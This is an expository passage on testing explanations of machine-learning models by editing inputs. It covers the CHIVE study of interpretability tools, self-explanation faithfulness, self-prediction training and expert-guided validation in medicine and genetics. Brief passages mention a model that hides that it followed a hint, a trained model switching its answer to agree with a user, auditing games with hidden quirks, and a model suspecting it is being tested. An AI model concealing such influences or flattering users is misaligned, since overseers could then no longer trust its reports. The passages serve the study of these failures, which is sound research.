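Planted hints make the cause easy to establish, but they cover only one kind of edit and one kind of behaviour. Mayne and colleagues add that the tests become less informative as newer models stop following the hints. CHIVE can find cases that nobody planted. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

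### Predicting the effect of an edit from inside the model

Karvonen and colleagues used simulatability to test *interpretability tools*, which are meant to reveal what happens inside a network. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the original prompt, the model's response and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They then let the predictor use one of three tools up to five times before it answered. All three read the model's activations:

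- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations from a chosen part of the conversation.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the activations at each chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks those activations down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The score is the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with two other predictors:

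| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens for Opus, the scores differed from the score without tools by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 per cent interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

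A lack of skill with the tools probably doesn't explain these results. Karvonen is the first author of the paper that introduced the activation oracles. His three co-authors on CHIVE also co-wrote that paper, and all three helped develop the NLA.

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled. In one case where the NLA made the prediction worse, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

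### Why the tools helped in earlier tests

The same kinds of tools had done well in *auditing games*. In these tests, researchers train a model to have a quirk that it hides, and auditors try to discover it. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this strategy fails on natural behaviour because the cause is usually something in the prompt. The parameter names max and min are already visible there, so finding them in the activations doesn't tell the predictor whether they caused the error.

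The NLA's descriptions rarely included this information. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common and appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But adding these clues to Opus's predictions from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they seem to have repeated what Opus could already infer.

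There are several possible reasons for this, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would have to examine the weights or the connections between parts of the network. Activations may also contain the information, but current tools may fail to extract it, or the predictors may need better ways of using the tools.

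The negative result also applies only to tools that read the model without changing it. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor edit the prompt, because that would reveal the answer. They excluded methods that alter activations because these come close to running the same experiment, so the result does not show how useful those methods are. Nobody knows the highest score achievable under this restriction, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

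Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of an edit has no use in itself, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They defend the test as a substitute for cases that nobody can check. For example, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. No simple edit to the prompt removes only that suspicion, so the tool's answer can't be checked against a known one. Failing on edits whose effects are known is a reason to trust a tool less in cases like this.

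This argument depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. A suspicion that appears nowhere in the conversation is more like the hidden word in an auditing game than like a parameter name, so activation tools might do better on such suspicions than on CHIVE's claims. CHIVE can't show whether they do, because it includes only causes that can be tested by editing the prompt.

Opus was wrong about roughly a quarter of the claims, even after the filters had removed many of the vague and unstable ones. This is a good reason to run an edit when it can test a claim.

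### Proposing hypotheses or choosing between them

Supporters of interpretability tools can reply that CHIVE tests the tools on the wrong task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the NLA in 2026, argue that such tools are useful mainly for proposing hypotheses. Even a tool that is often wrong can point researchers to a cause they had not considered, which they can then test with an experiment. CHIVE gives the predictor a hypothesis, so it measures only how well the predictor judges whether that hypothesis is correct.

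Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their case with four examples of causes they found with the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether a language model could have guessed these causes without the tool. They wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause, and asked Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 ten times each for their five best guesses. Both models were trained only on data from before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have memorised its findings. Another model judged whether each guess matched the published cause.

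| Behaviour | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1: right in first three guesses | Opus 4.5: right in first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and reports the correct answer | The model had already worked out the answer itself | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
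| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model plans the final word in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps returning to a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could usually guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, the harder task is to choose among the guesses.

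Four examples are too few to establish this. Karvonen and colleagues also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included helpful details. The examples all come from one paper, whose authors may have preferred causes that are easy to understand. A fairer test would use many behaviours, have people who don't know the causes write the descriptions, and compare guesses made with and without the tool.

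The test also starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help people scan many conversations for something unusual, or form ideas about a model with a hidden quirk.

Choosing the right guess without an experiment matters more for some causes than for others. If all 100 guesses concern the wording of a prompt, an experimenter can test each with 30 responses, for a total of 3,000. But an experimenter cannot show by editing the prompt that faulty training examples made a model answer in Russian. That would require inspecting the training data or training the model again without those examples, so a tool that could narrow down the guesses would save much more work in that case.

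### Asking the model about itself

Researchers can try to predict a model's behaviour from the model's own explanations of it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the reliability of these explanations varied greatly between models and tasks. Of two later studies led by Harry Mayne of the University of Oxford, one had a discouraging result and the other a more favourable one.

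The discouraging study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), asked seven language models to make a decision and then edit the input so that they would have decided differently. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, so the experimenters could run each model on all 1,920 combinations and find the smallest edit that would change each decision.

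When the prompt did not ask for a small edit, the models usually proposed one that worked but was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but when asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the maximum size, number of rooms and number of floors in 46 per cent of cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest working edit only 15 per cent of the time.

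Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for this failure. Unstable decisions did not explain it. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of the failed edits still failed under all 50 versions of the prompt. Trouble measuring distance could not explain it for o3, which always identified the closest of four given inputs. They also reviewed 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, and none addressed how the model itself would respond to the edited input. Telling the model to consider this raised its success rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

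The more favourable study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, set an easier task. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make decisions about 7,000 cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar real case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

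gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped on average. The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 43 per cent for predictions of diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

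Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

The two studies are compatible. An explanation can correctly convey that age matters to a decision without giving the age at which the decision changes, and knowing that age matters is often enough to predict a similar case.

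The favourable study also provides only limited evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The gain from the original explanations was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger, and the replacements achieved about nine tenths of it. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the decision, which another model can provide.

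Chance also limits the predictions, because if a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation lets an observer predict them all. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even perfect knowledge of the model's most likely answers would give a gain of 78 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent they measured. For the same reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging an explanation from a single run.

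### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Standard training gives models little incentive to learn to predict how they would respond to a different prompt, so several groups have trained them to do this directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for written reasoning that lets another model predict its answer to an edited prompt. The reward discourages the model from concealing that it followed a hint, but not from following it. In one example, the trained model gave reasons why eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to agree with the user, who thought it was fine.

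On planted hints, this training raised the score by about 35 points. The score combines the share of influential hints that the observer detects with the share of harmless ones that it correctly dismisses. On one dataset, the observer's detection rate rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. With more general edits, such as reversing a question from "most" to "least", accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the answers became more predictable, not because the reasoning became more informative.

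The training also did not carry over between hints and general edits. It raised the score only from 53 to 57 per cent on hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. A model can therefore learn to report one kind of influence without learning to report others.

Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models on CHIVE's more varied claims. They showed a model its own response and asked it to predict, "yes" or "no", whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new investigations, both improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversation and question.

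The training also helped with planted hints, which Karvonen and colleagues had not targeted. In one test, users stated their own opinion before asking whether somebody had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it said this in 82 per cent of the cases where it was true and 9 per cent of those where it was false. The larger model never said this before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11 per cent of the cases where it was true.

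The results were less encouraging when the models had to explain their behaviour in their own words. Before training, their explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weaker models but made stronger models' predictions worse, because they confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues may have got a more favourable result because they tested decisions based on a short list of facts, which are easier to explain than odd behaviour in long conversations.

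### Does a model know more about itself than others can learn?

A model trained to predict its own behaviour may succeed by learning general facts about that behaviour, which another model could learn from the same data. It may also have *privileged access*, meaning it uses information about its internal state that outsiders lack. The usual test is to train two models on the same data about one of them. If that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, this suggests privileged access.

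In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report such an advantage on three tasks, including predicting how an answer changes when a hint is removed. On another task, models had to describe what activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. A much larger Llama model scored 64, then 74 after Li and colleagues improved how they translated the smaller model's activations for it. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 77, so the advantage extends to closely related models.

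Training a model to explain its behaviour raises a further problem, because the training also changes the model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint, using labels based on its behaviour before training. Penalising changes to the model's ordinary answers reduced those changes but did not eliminate them. Where the old labels no longer matched the model's behaviour, its explanations agreed with its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for planted hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals.

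This is surprising because the training never included labels for the new behaviour. One possible reason is that the model learned to use the same internal steps to answer a question and to predict its answer. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one run into another at many positions. The effects of this copying on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

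The training labels did not have to come from the same model. Labels from a Llama model matched Qwen's behaviour on only 53 per cent of examples, but Qwen trained on them still described its own current behaviour better than it described Llama's. Its accuracy fell from 88 per cent with its own labels to 69 per cent with Llama's. Each experiment trained and tested a model on a single type of cue, so they do not show whether the result would hold for the varied edits in CHIVE.

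Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access on those edits. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about each model, and for both sets of claims, the other model predicted as well as the one described. Adding a penalty similar to Guo and colleagues' kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

Li and colleagues used the same two models and found an advantage on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may depend on details of the experiment, or that it may appear only after a model has learned its general tendencies, which takes more data when the edits are varied. Repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of CHIVE data would test the second explanation.

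## How do these hypotheses guide the validation of a model?

*Validating* a model means checking whether it is fit for a particular use. People usually do this by measuring its accuracy on data it did not train on. But those data often come from the same source as the training data, so a model can score well by relying on something that won't hold elsewhere. Comparing the model's outputs for an input and an edited copy shows what the output depends on. To use this pair in validation, the experimenter also needs people who know the subject to say what the edit should do to the output.

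### Comparing the effect with an expectation

Comparing the measured effect with the expectation gives four possible results, shown here for a network that scores loan applications.

| | The output changes | The output hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| **It should change** | *Expected sensitivity*: the score rises when income rises | *Missing sensitivity*: the score stays the same when the applicant's debts double |
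| **It should not change** | *Unwanted sensitivity*: the score falls when only the applicant's name changes | *Expected invariance*: the score stays the same when only the name changes |

An output that changes in the wrong direction, such as a score that falls when income rises, counts as unwanted sensitivity even though people expected the output to change.

It is reassuring when the output changes as expected, but it may have changed for some other reason. The experimenter should next try a placebo edit, then repeat the original edit from other starting points to see whether the size of the effect is also reasonable. If the output doesn't change when it was expected to, the experimenter should first try a larger edit, measure the logit and change any redundant features together. If the output still doesn't change, the training data may contain too few examples in which the feature mattered.

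If a model responds to an edit that it should ignore, validators should first check that the edit changed nothing else, then test held-out inputs to see how common the fault is, and then search the training data for its source. If the model seems to ignore the edit as expected, they need enough runs to rule out an effect that would matter, and separate results for different groups of people.

Experts should write down what they expect before they see the output, because people are good at finding reasons for an answer they have already seen.

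### Stretching a heartbeat

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) describes a tool that lets doctors compare a network with their own expectations. The network sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, into four classes: normal, supraventricular and ventricular (two kinds of beat that start in the wrong place), and fusion (a mixture of normal and ventricular). It classified 98.3 per cent of the test beats correctly. But 89 per cent of the beats in the data were normal, and the network classified only about 70 per cent of the supraventricular and fusion beats correctly.

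The tool shows the 50 training beats that the network represents most similarly to the current one, with their labels. The doctor can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the beat and see how the labels of its 50 neighbours change. Suresh and colleagues chose these edits with a cardiologist. In their example, the network labels a narrow beat supraventricular. A user who thinks it did so because the beat is narrow stretches the beat and, as expected, more of its neighbours are then normal.

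Eleven doctors and three medical students tried three versions of the tool. One version highlighted the regions of the beat that LIME rated as important, another showed the similar beats, and the third showed both the similar beats and the editor. Each version included 12 beats, four of which the network had misclassified. The table shows the average share of predictions that participants agreed with.

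| Network's prediction | Highlighted regions | Similar beats | Similar beats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown the highlighted regions, participants accepted wrong predictions at least as readily as correct ones. Seven of them first leaned towards the right answer, then convinced themselves that the network's wrong one was correct. Seeing similar beats made participants more cautious, though they often asked for more information instead of disagreeing outright.

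The editor did not lower agreement with wrong predictions any further. It always came last, so its effect can't be separated from practice or tiredness. The evidence for the editor comes from how people used it. Ten participants tested a hypothesis with it, and several made small edits to see how easily the prediction changed. Some medical students did not use it because they could not think of anything to test.

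A mistaken expectation can make the comparison misleading, and it led one participant to count an unwanted sensitivity as an expected one. The network had labelled a beat ventricular. The participant believed that ventricular beats are narrow, predicted that stretching this one would change the label to normal, and became more confident in the network when that happened. But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant pointed out, so stretching the beat should, if anything, have made it look more ventricular.

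Other results weaken this test further. Edits that participants expected to move a beat towards an abnormal class often moved it towards normal instead, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the small number of abnormal beats in the training data. If many different edits push beats towards normal, a shift after stretching is weak evidence that width matters. Compressing the same beat would have been a simple control. If the model had also classified the compressed beat as normal, the narrowness could not have been the reason.

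### Asking experts to explain a generator's edits

Doctors can only test edits they think of. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, let a generative model propose the edits and asked experts to explain them afterwards. They covered eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the outside of the eye. Their method has four stages:

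1. Train a classifier for the task and check that it performs well on held-out images.
2. Train an image generator to reproduce each image closely enough that the classifier gives the copy a similar prediction. This forces the generator to represent the details that the classifier uses.
3. Raise and lower each of the generator's internal style settings in turn, and measure the change in the classifier's prediction. Rank the settings by the share of images whose predicted probability moves by more than 0.15.
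4. Show the paired images for the top settings to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers, who describe what changed and suggest why it might affect the prediction.

Some of the sensitivities were expected. Enlarging the left side of the heart raised the prediction of an abnormal X-ray, and adding the spokes of a cortical cataract raised the prediction of a cataract. These results show that the method can recover signs doctors already know.

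Other cues probably came from how the data were collected. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of both low haemoglobin and female sex, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. Darker chest X-rays were more likely to get the label "abnormal". The panel suggested that the classifier had picked up traces of portable machines, which give less consistent exposure and which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds.

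When a change to the input moves the prediction in an unexpected direction, the cause can also lie in the data. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, but a thicker ring lowered the model's prediction of high blood sugar. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

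These explanations are hypotheses, and experts can find one for almost any result. For example, the classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays was less likely to predict that a patient was Black if the collarbones sat higher in the image, which is typical of bedside X-rays. The panel expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays because they have higher hospitalisation rates, but that would have produced the opposite effect. Lang and colleagues then noted that bedside X-rays in this dataset came disproportionately from white patients, which fits the result. They call for more investigation, and an obvious test would be to retrain the classifier on data with the same share of bedside X-rays in each group.

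Lang and colleagues stress that the method was not designed to establish causes in patients. They aimed for classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.8, but the one for high blood sugar reached only 0.70. That weaker classifier produced one of the most interesting leads, which is that paler eyelid edges raise the prediction of high blood sugar, perhaps because diabetes affects the glands there. Nobody had a firm expectation for that edit, so it does not fit any of the four groups until somebody examines the eyelids of people with and without diabetes.

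### Checking a predicted change in living cells

In genetics, researchers can sometimes make the same edit in the laboratory that they make to a model's input. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a network from Google DeepMind that takes about a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given tissue. The paper estimates the effect of a *variant*, a difference in DNA between people, by running the network on the reference sequence and the altered one and comparing the predictions.

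They compared these predicted effects with data on people who carry different variants, using 17,675 cases in which statistical analysis had identified the variant likely to be responsible for a difference in a gene's activity. In 80 per cent of comparisons, on average across tissues, AlphaGenome gave a higher score to a variant that raises a gene's activity than to one that lowers it. The best earlier model did so in 75 per cent. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50, but only 0.10 when they ignored the signs of the effects. AlphaGenome was therefore much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

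The network predicted the direction of a variant's effect more accurately when its scores were large. When Avsec and colleagues kept only scores large enough to get the direction right 90 per cent of the time, they covered 41 per cent of the variants, up from 19 per cent for the earlier model. They also found that when experimenters silence *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that boost a gene from a distance, the network underestimates the effect of silencing those very far from the gene.

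Direct edits give similar results. *ShiftCache* (2026) compares the predicted effects of deleting single letters with measurements from a reporter assay, which tests how strongly each version of a sequence switches on a marker gene. For 68 positions in the control region of one gene, the ordinary correlation was 0.61 but the rank correlation was 0.32. For 59 positions in another gene, the figures were 0.64 and 0.29. This can happen when a model predicts a few large effects well but puts the many small ones in the wrong order.

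In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed DNA in a line of human blood cells to study the gene that makes people rhesus-positive. AlphaGenome predicted that changing one letter near the start of the gene would strongly reduce its activity, and that changing another letter 12 positions away would reduce it slightly. The edit at the first position did reduce both the gene's activity and the amount of its protein on the cells.

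But the edit was confounded, because the editing tool also changed neighbouring letters. Liu and colleagues count this in the model's favour, since the model had predicted that each extra change would also lower activity. Still, the experiment did not measure the effect of changing the single letter alone. A fairer comparison would run the model on the exact sequences found in the edited cells. The article also describes the weaker site inconsistently, reporting a "marked reduction" in one place and no meaningful change in another. Two sites, both chosen because the model predicted a decrease, cannot show how often such predictions are right.

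### True of the model, false of biology

Laboratory tests are necessary because a hypothesis can be true of the model but false of the world, as with the law-school network. Suppose a protein switches on a gene by binding to a G at position 5, and every training sequence with a G there also happens to have a T at position 9. A model that uses only position 9 will predict all of these sequences correctly. Changing the T but not the G will lower its prediction, even though the gene in a cell depends on the G and not the T. An experiment that changes one letter at a time can reveal this error, which testing the model on more sequences with the same pattern cannot do.

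How much such an error matters depends on how the model is used. A laboratory that uses a genetic model to choose 20 variants for testing can tolerate false leads because its experiments will expose them, but a company that uses the same model to choose a DNA edit for a patient cannot tolerate such errors. Most predictions will never be tested in a laboratory. According to *GIA* (2026), a study of the genetics of ageing, AlphaGenome's developers have already computed predictions for about 9 billion possible single-letter variants.

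### Repairing a fault and testing again

Once experts agree that a sensitivity is unwanted, the developers can try to remove it. For example, a hospital might have a classifier that flags a chest X-ray if its probability of being abnormal is at least 0.5.

1. **Suspicious pair.** Darkening a healthy patient's X-ray by a fifth raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.62. A radiologist says that the exposure should not matter.
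2. **General claim.** For this hospital's healthy patients, darkening an X-ray by a fifth raises the probability by at least 0.1 on average.
3. **Held-out test.** On 200 new X-rays, the average rise is 0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.21. The number of flagged images goes up from 20 to 58. A placebo edit, faint noise of the same numerical size, raises the probability by only 0.01.
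4. **Repair.** The training data show that 70 per cent of the dark bedside X-rays are abnormal, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The developers retrain the classifier on copies of the images with randomly altered brightness and contrast.
5. **Retest.** They run the old and new versions on another 200 healthy X-rays. They also test for faults that the repair could have caused, including on 100 patients with emphysema, a disease that makes the lungs look darker.

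| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in probability after darkening | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Healthy X-rays flagged after darkening, out of 200 | 55 | 23 |
| Average rise after adding the word "portable" in a corner | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Emphysema cases flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 78 |

The repair fixed the original fault but created two others. The classifier can no longer use exposure to recognize images from bedside machines, so it relies more on the label that some of these machines print on the image. It has also become less sensitive to darkness that is a real sign of disease. It misses 14 emphysema cases that the old version caught and catches only two that the old version missed.

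The developers might instead cover the printed labels and adjust every image to the same overall brightness, which would leave diseased lungs darker than the rest of the picture. They would then need new X-rays for the next test.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a network that identifies which application, such as Skype or Netflix, sent a packet of encrypted internet traffic. The network was right 93.6 per cent of the time. But the packets contain port numbers, which direct traffic to the right program, and sequence numbers, which keep packets in order. In the dataset, which is widely used, 87 per cent of the combinations of ports and protocol occurred with only one application. A simple model given only the ports and one sequence number was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

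When Cherepanov and colleagues masked these fields, the network's accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent. After they retrained it with the fields masked, its accuracy reached 91.1 per cent. The fall may exaggerate how much the network needed the fields, because its original training included no masked packets. The recovery shows that the rest of the packet contains enough information to separate the applications in this dataset, but not that this information is more meaningful than the masked fields. Other incidental details of the recording, such as the time or the computer used, could also identify an application. A stronger test would use traffic that other people recorded on another network.

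Network experts can also predict an invariance here. Properly encrypted data look like random noise, so most of a packet's encrypted content should not affect the prediction. Scores for each byte's importance supported this, as only the first bytes of the content made a consistent difference. In earlier work by the same group, removing the rest of the content did not reduce accuracy.

### Which hypothesis to test first

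A search can produce more suspicious pairs than anyone has time to investigate. One way to rank them is to estimate the harm each fault would cause in a year:

expected harm = number of affected inputs × change in the error rate × harm per error

Validation should measure the effect as the change in wrong decisions, not in the logit. Suppose the imagined hospital takes 2,000 dark X-rays of healthy people a year and has 50 patients a year with undiagnosed emphysema. With the original fault, the classifier flags an extra 19 per cent of those X-rays, or 380 false alarms. The repaired classifier misses an extra 12 per cent of the emphysema patients, or six people.

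If missing a case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the six missed cases are as bad as 600 false alarms and are the more urgent problem, even though they affect far fewer people. If it is only 50 times as bad, they are equivalent to 300 false alarms, and the actual false alarms are more urgent. The order changes at about 63 times. Doctors and patients have to judge the relative harm, because experiments on the classifier can't measure it.

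Lang and colleagues rank edits by the share of images whose prediction changes by more than 0.15. This ranking combines effect and frequency but leaves out harm. It also counts how many images respond to an edit, which may differ from how often the change occurs in practice. For example, a classifier could respond to eyeliner in every photograph and still cause few errors in a clinic where hardly anyone wears it.

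Natural frequency is also a poor guide if somebody may want to fool the model. A traffic light rarely appears beside a bee by accident, but an attacker can put one there, as in the copy/paste attacks described earlier. Total harm across all users can also hide a fault that mainly affects one group, so each group's harm needs its own estimate.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Every test so far has used only a model's outputs. Lee and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because two models can behave identically on a test while one uses sound reasoning and the other a fragile shortcut. They propose that an explanation of a model's internals can serve as an evaluation if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Developers could use falsifiable claims to find and repair the cause of a known fault, reproducible claims to detect bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, and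 predictive claims to identify failures before anyone has seen them.

Their example of bad reasoning behind an acceptable answer is a translation. An English sentence about a doctor gives no clue to the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model uses the masculine form. That translation is valid, so it would pass any accuracy test. The model may have used the masculine as a default, or it may have inferred from the profession that the doctor is a man. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. It would show bias only if it represents "doctor" rather than "male". If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, inputs that resemble that data cannot show which of the two the neuron represents.

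Finding the neuron therefore isn't enough to answer the question. Researchers would also have to run the model on inputs with female doctors and with men in other jobs, and see when the neuron responds. This test again uses edited inputs, but it takes the measurement inside the network.

Internal features also often fail to meet the earlier criteria for a debugging claim (a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear conditions for success or failure). Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also describe successes. In one, experts corrected the medical concepts a network had detected in knee X-rays, and its assessments of arthritis improved considerably. But that network had been built around concepts chosen by experts, and such concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

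Behavioural evidence depends on people thinking of the right inputs, a weakness that better interpretability could reduce. Models for judging whether one sentence follows from another scored well for some time before researchers noticed that the models could often answer from only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues hope that internal methods will find such shortcuts without a lucky guess. No one has yet shown that current tools can do this reliably, and in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues they did not help predict the effects of edits. But if an internal explanation implies that a certain edit will change the output, a developer can run that edit on new inputs, and a failed prediction counts against the explanation.
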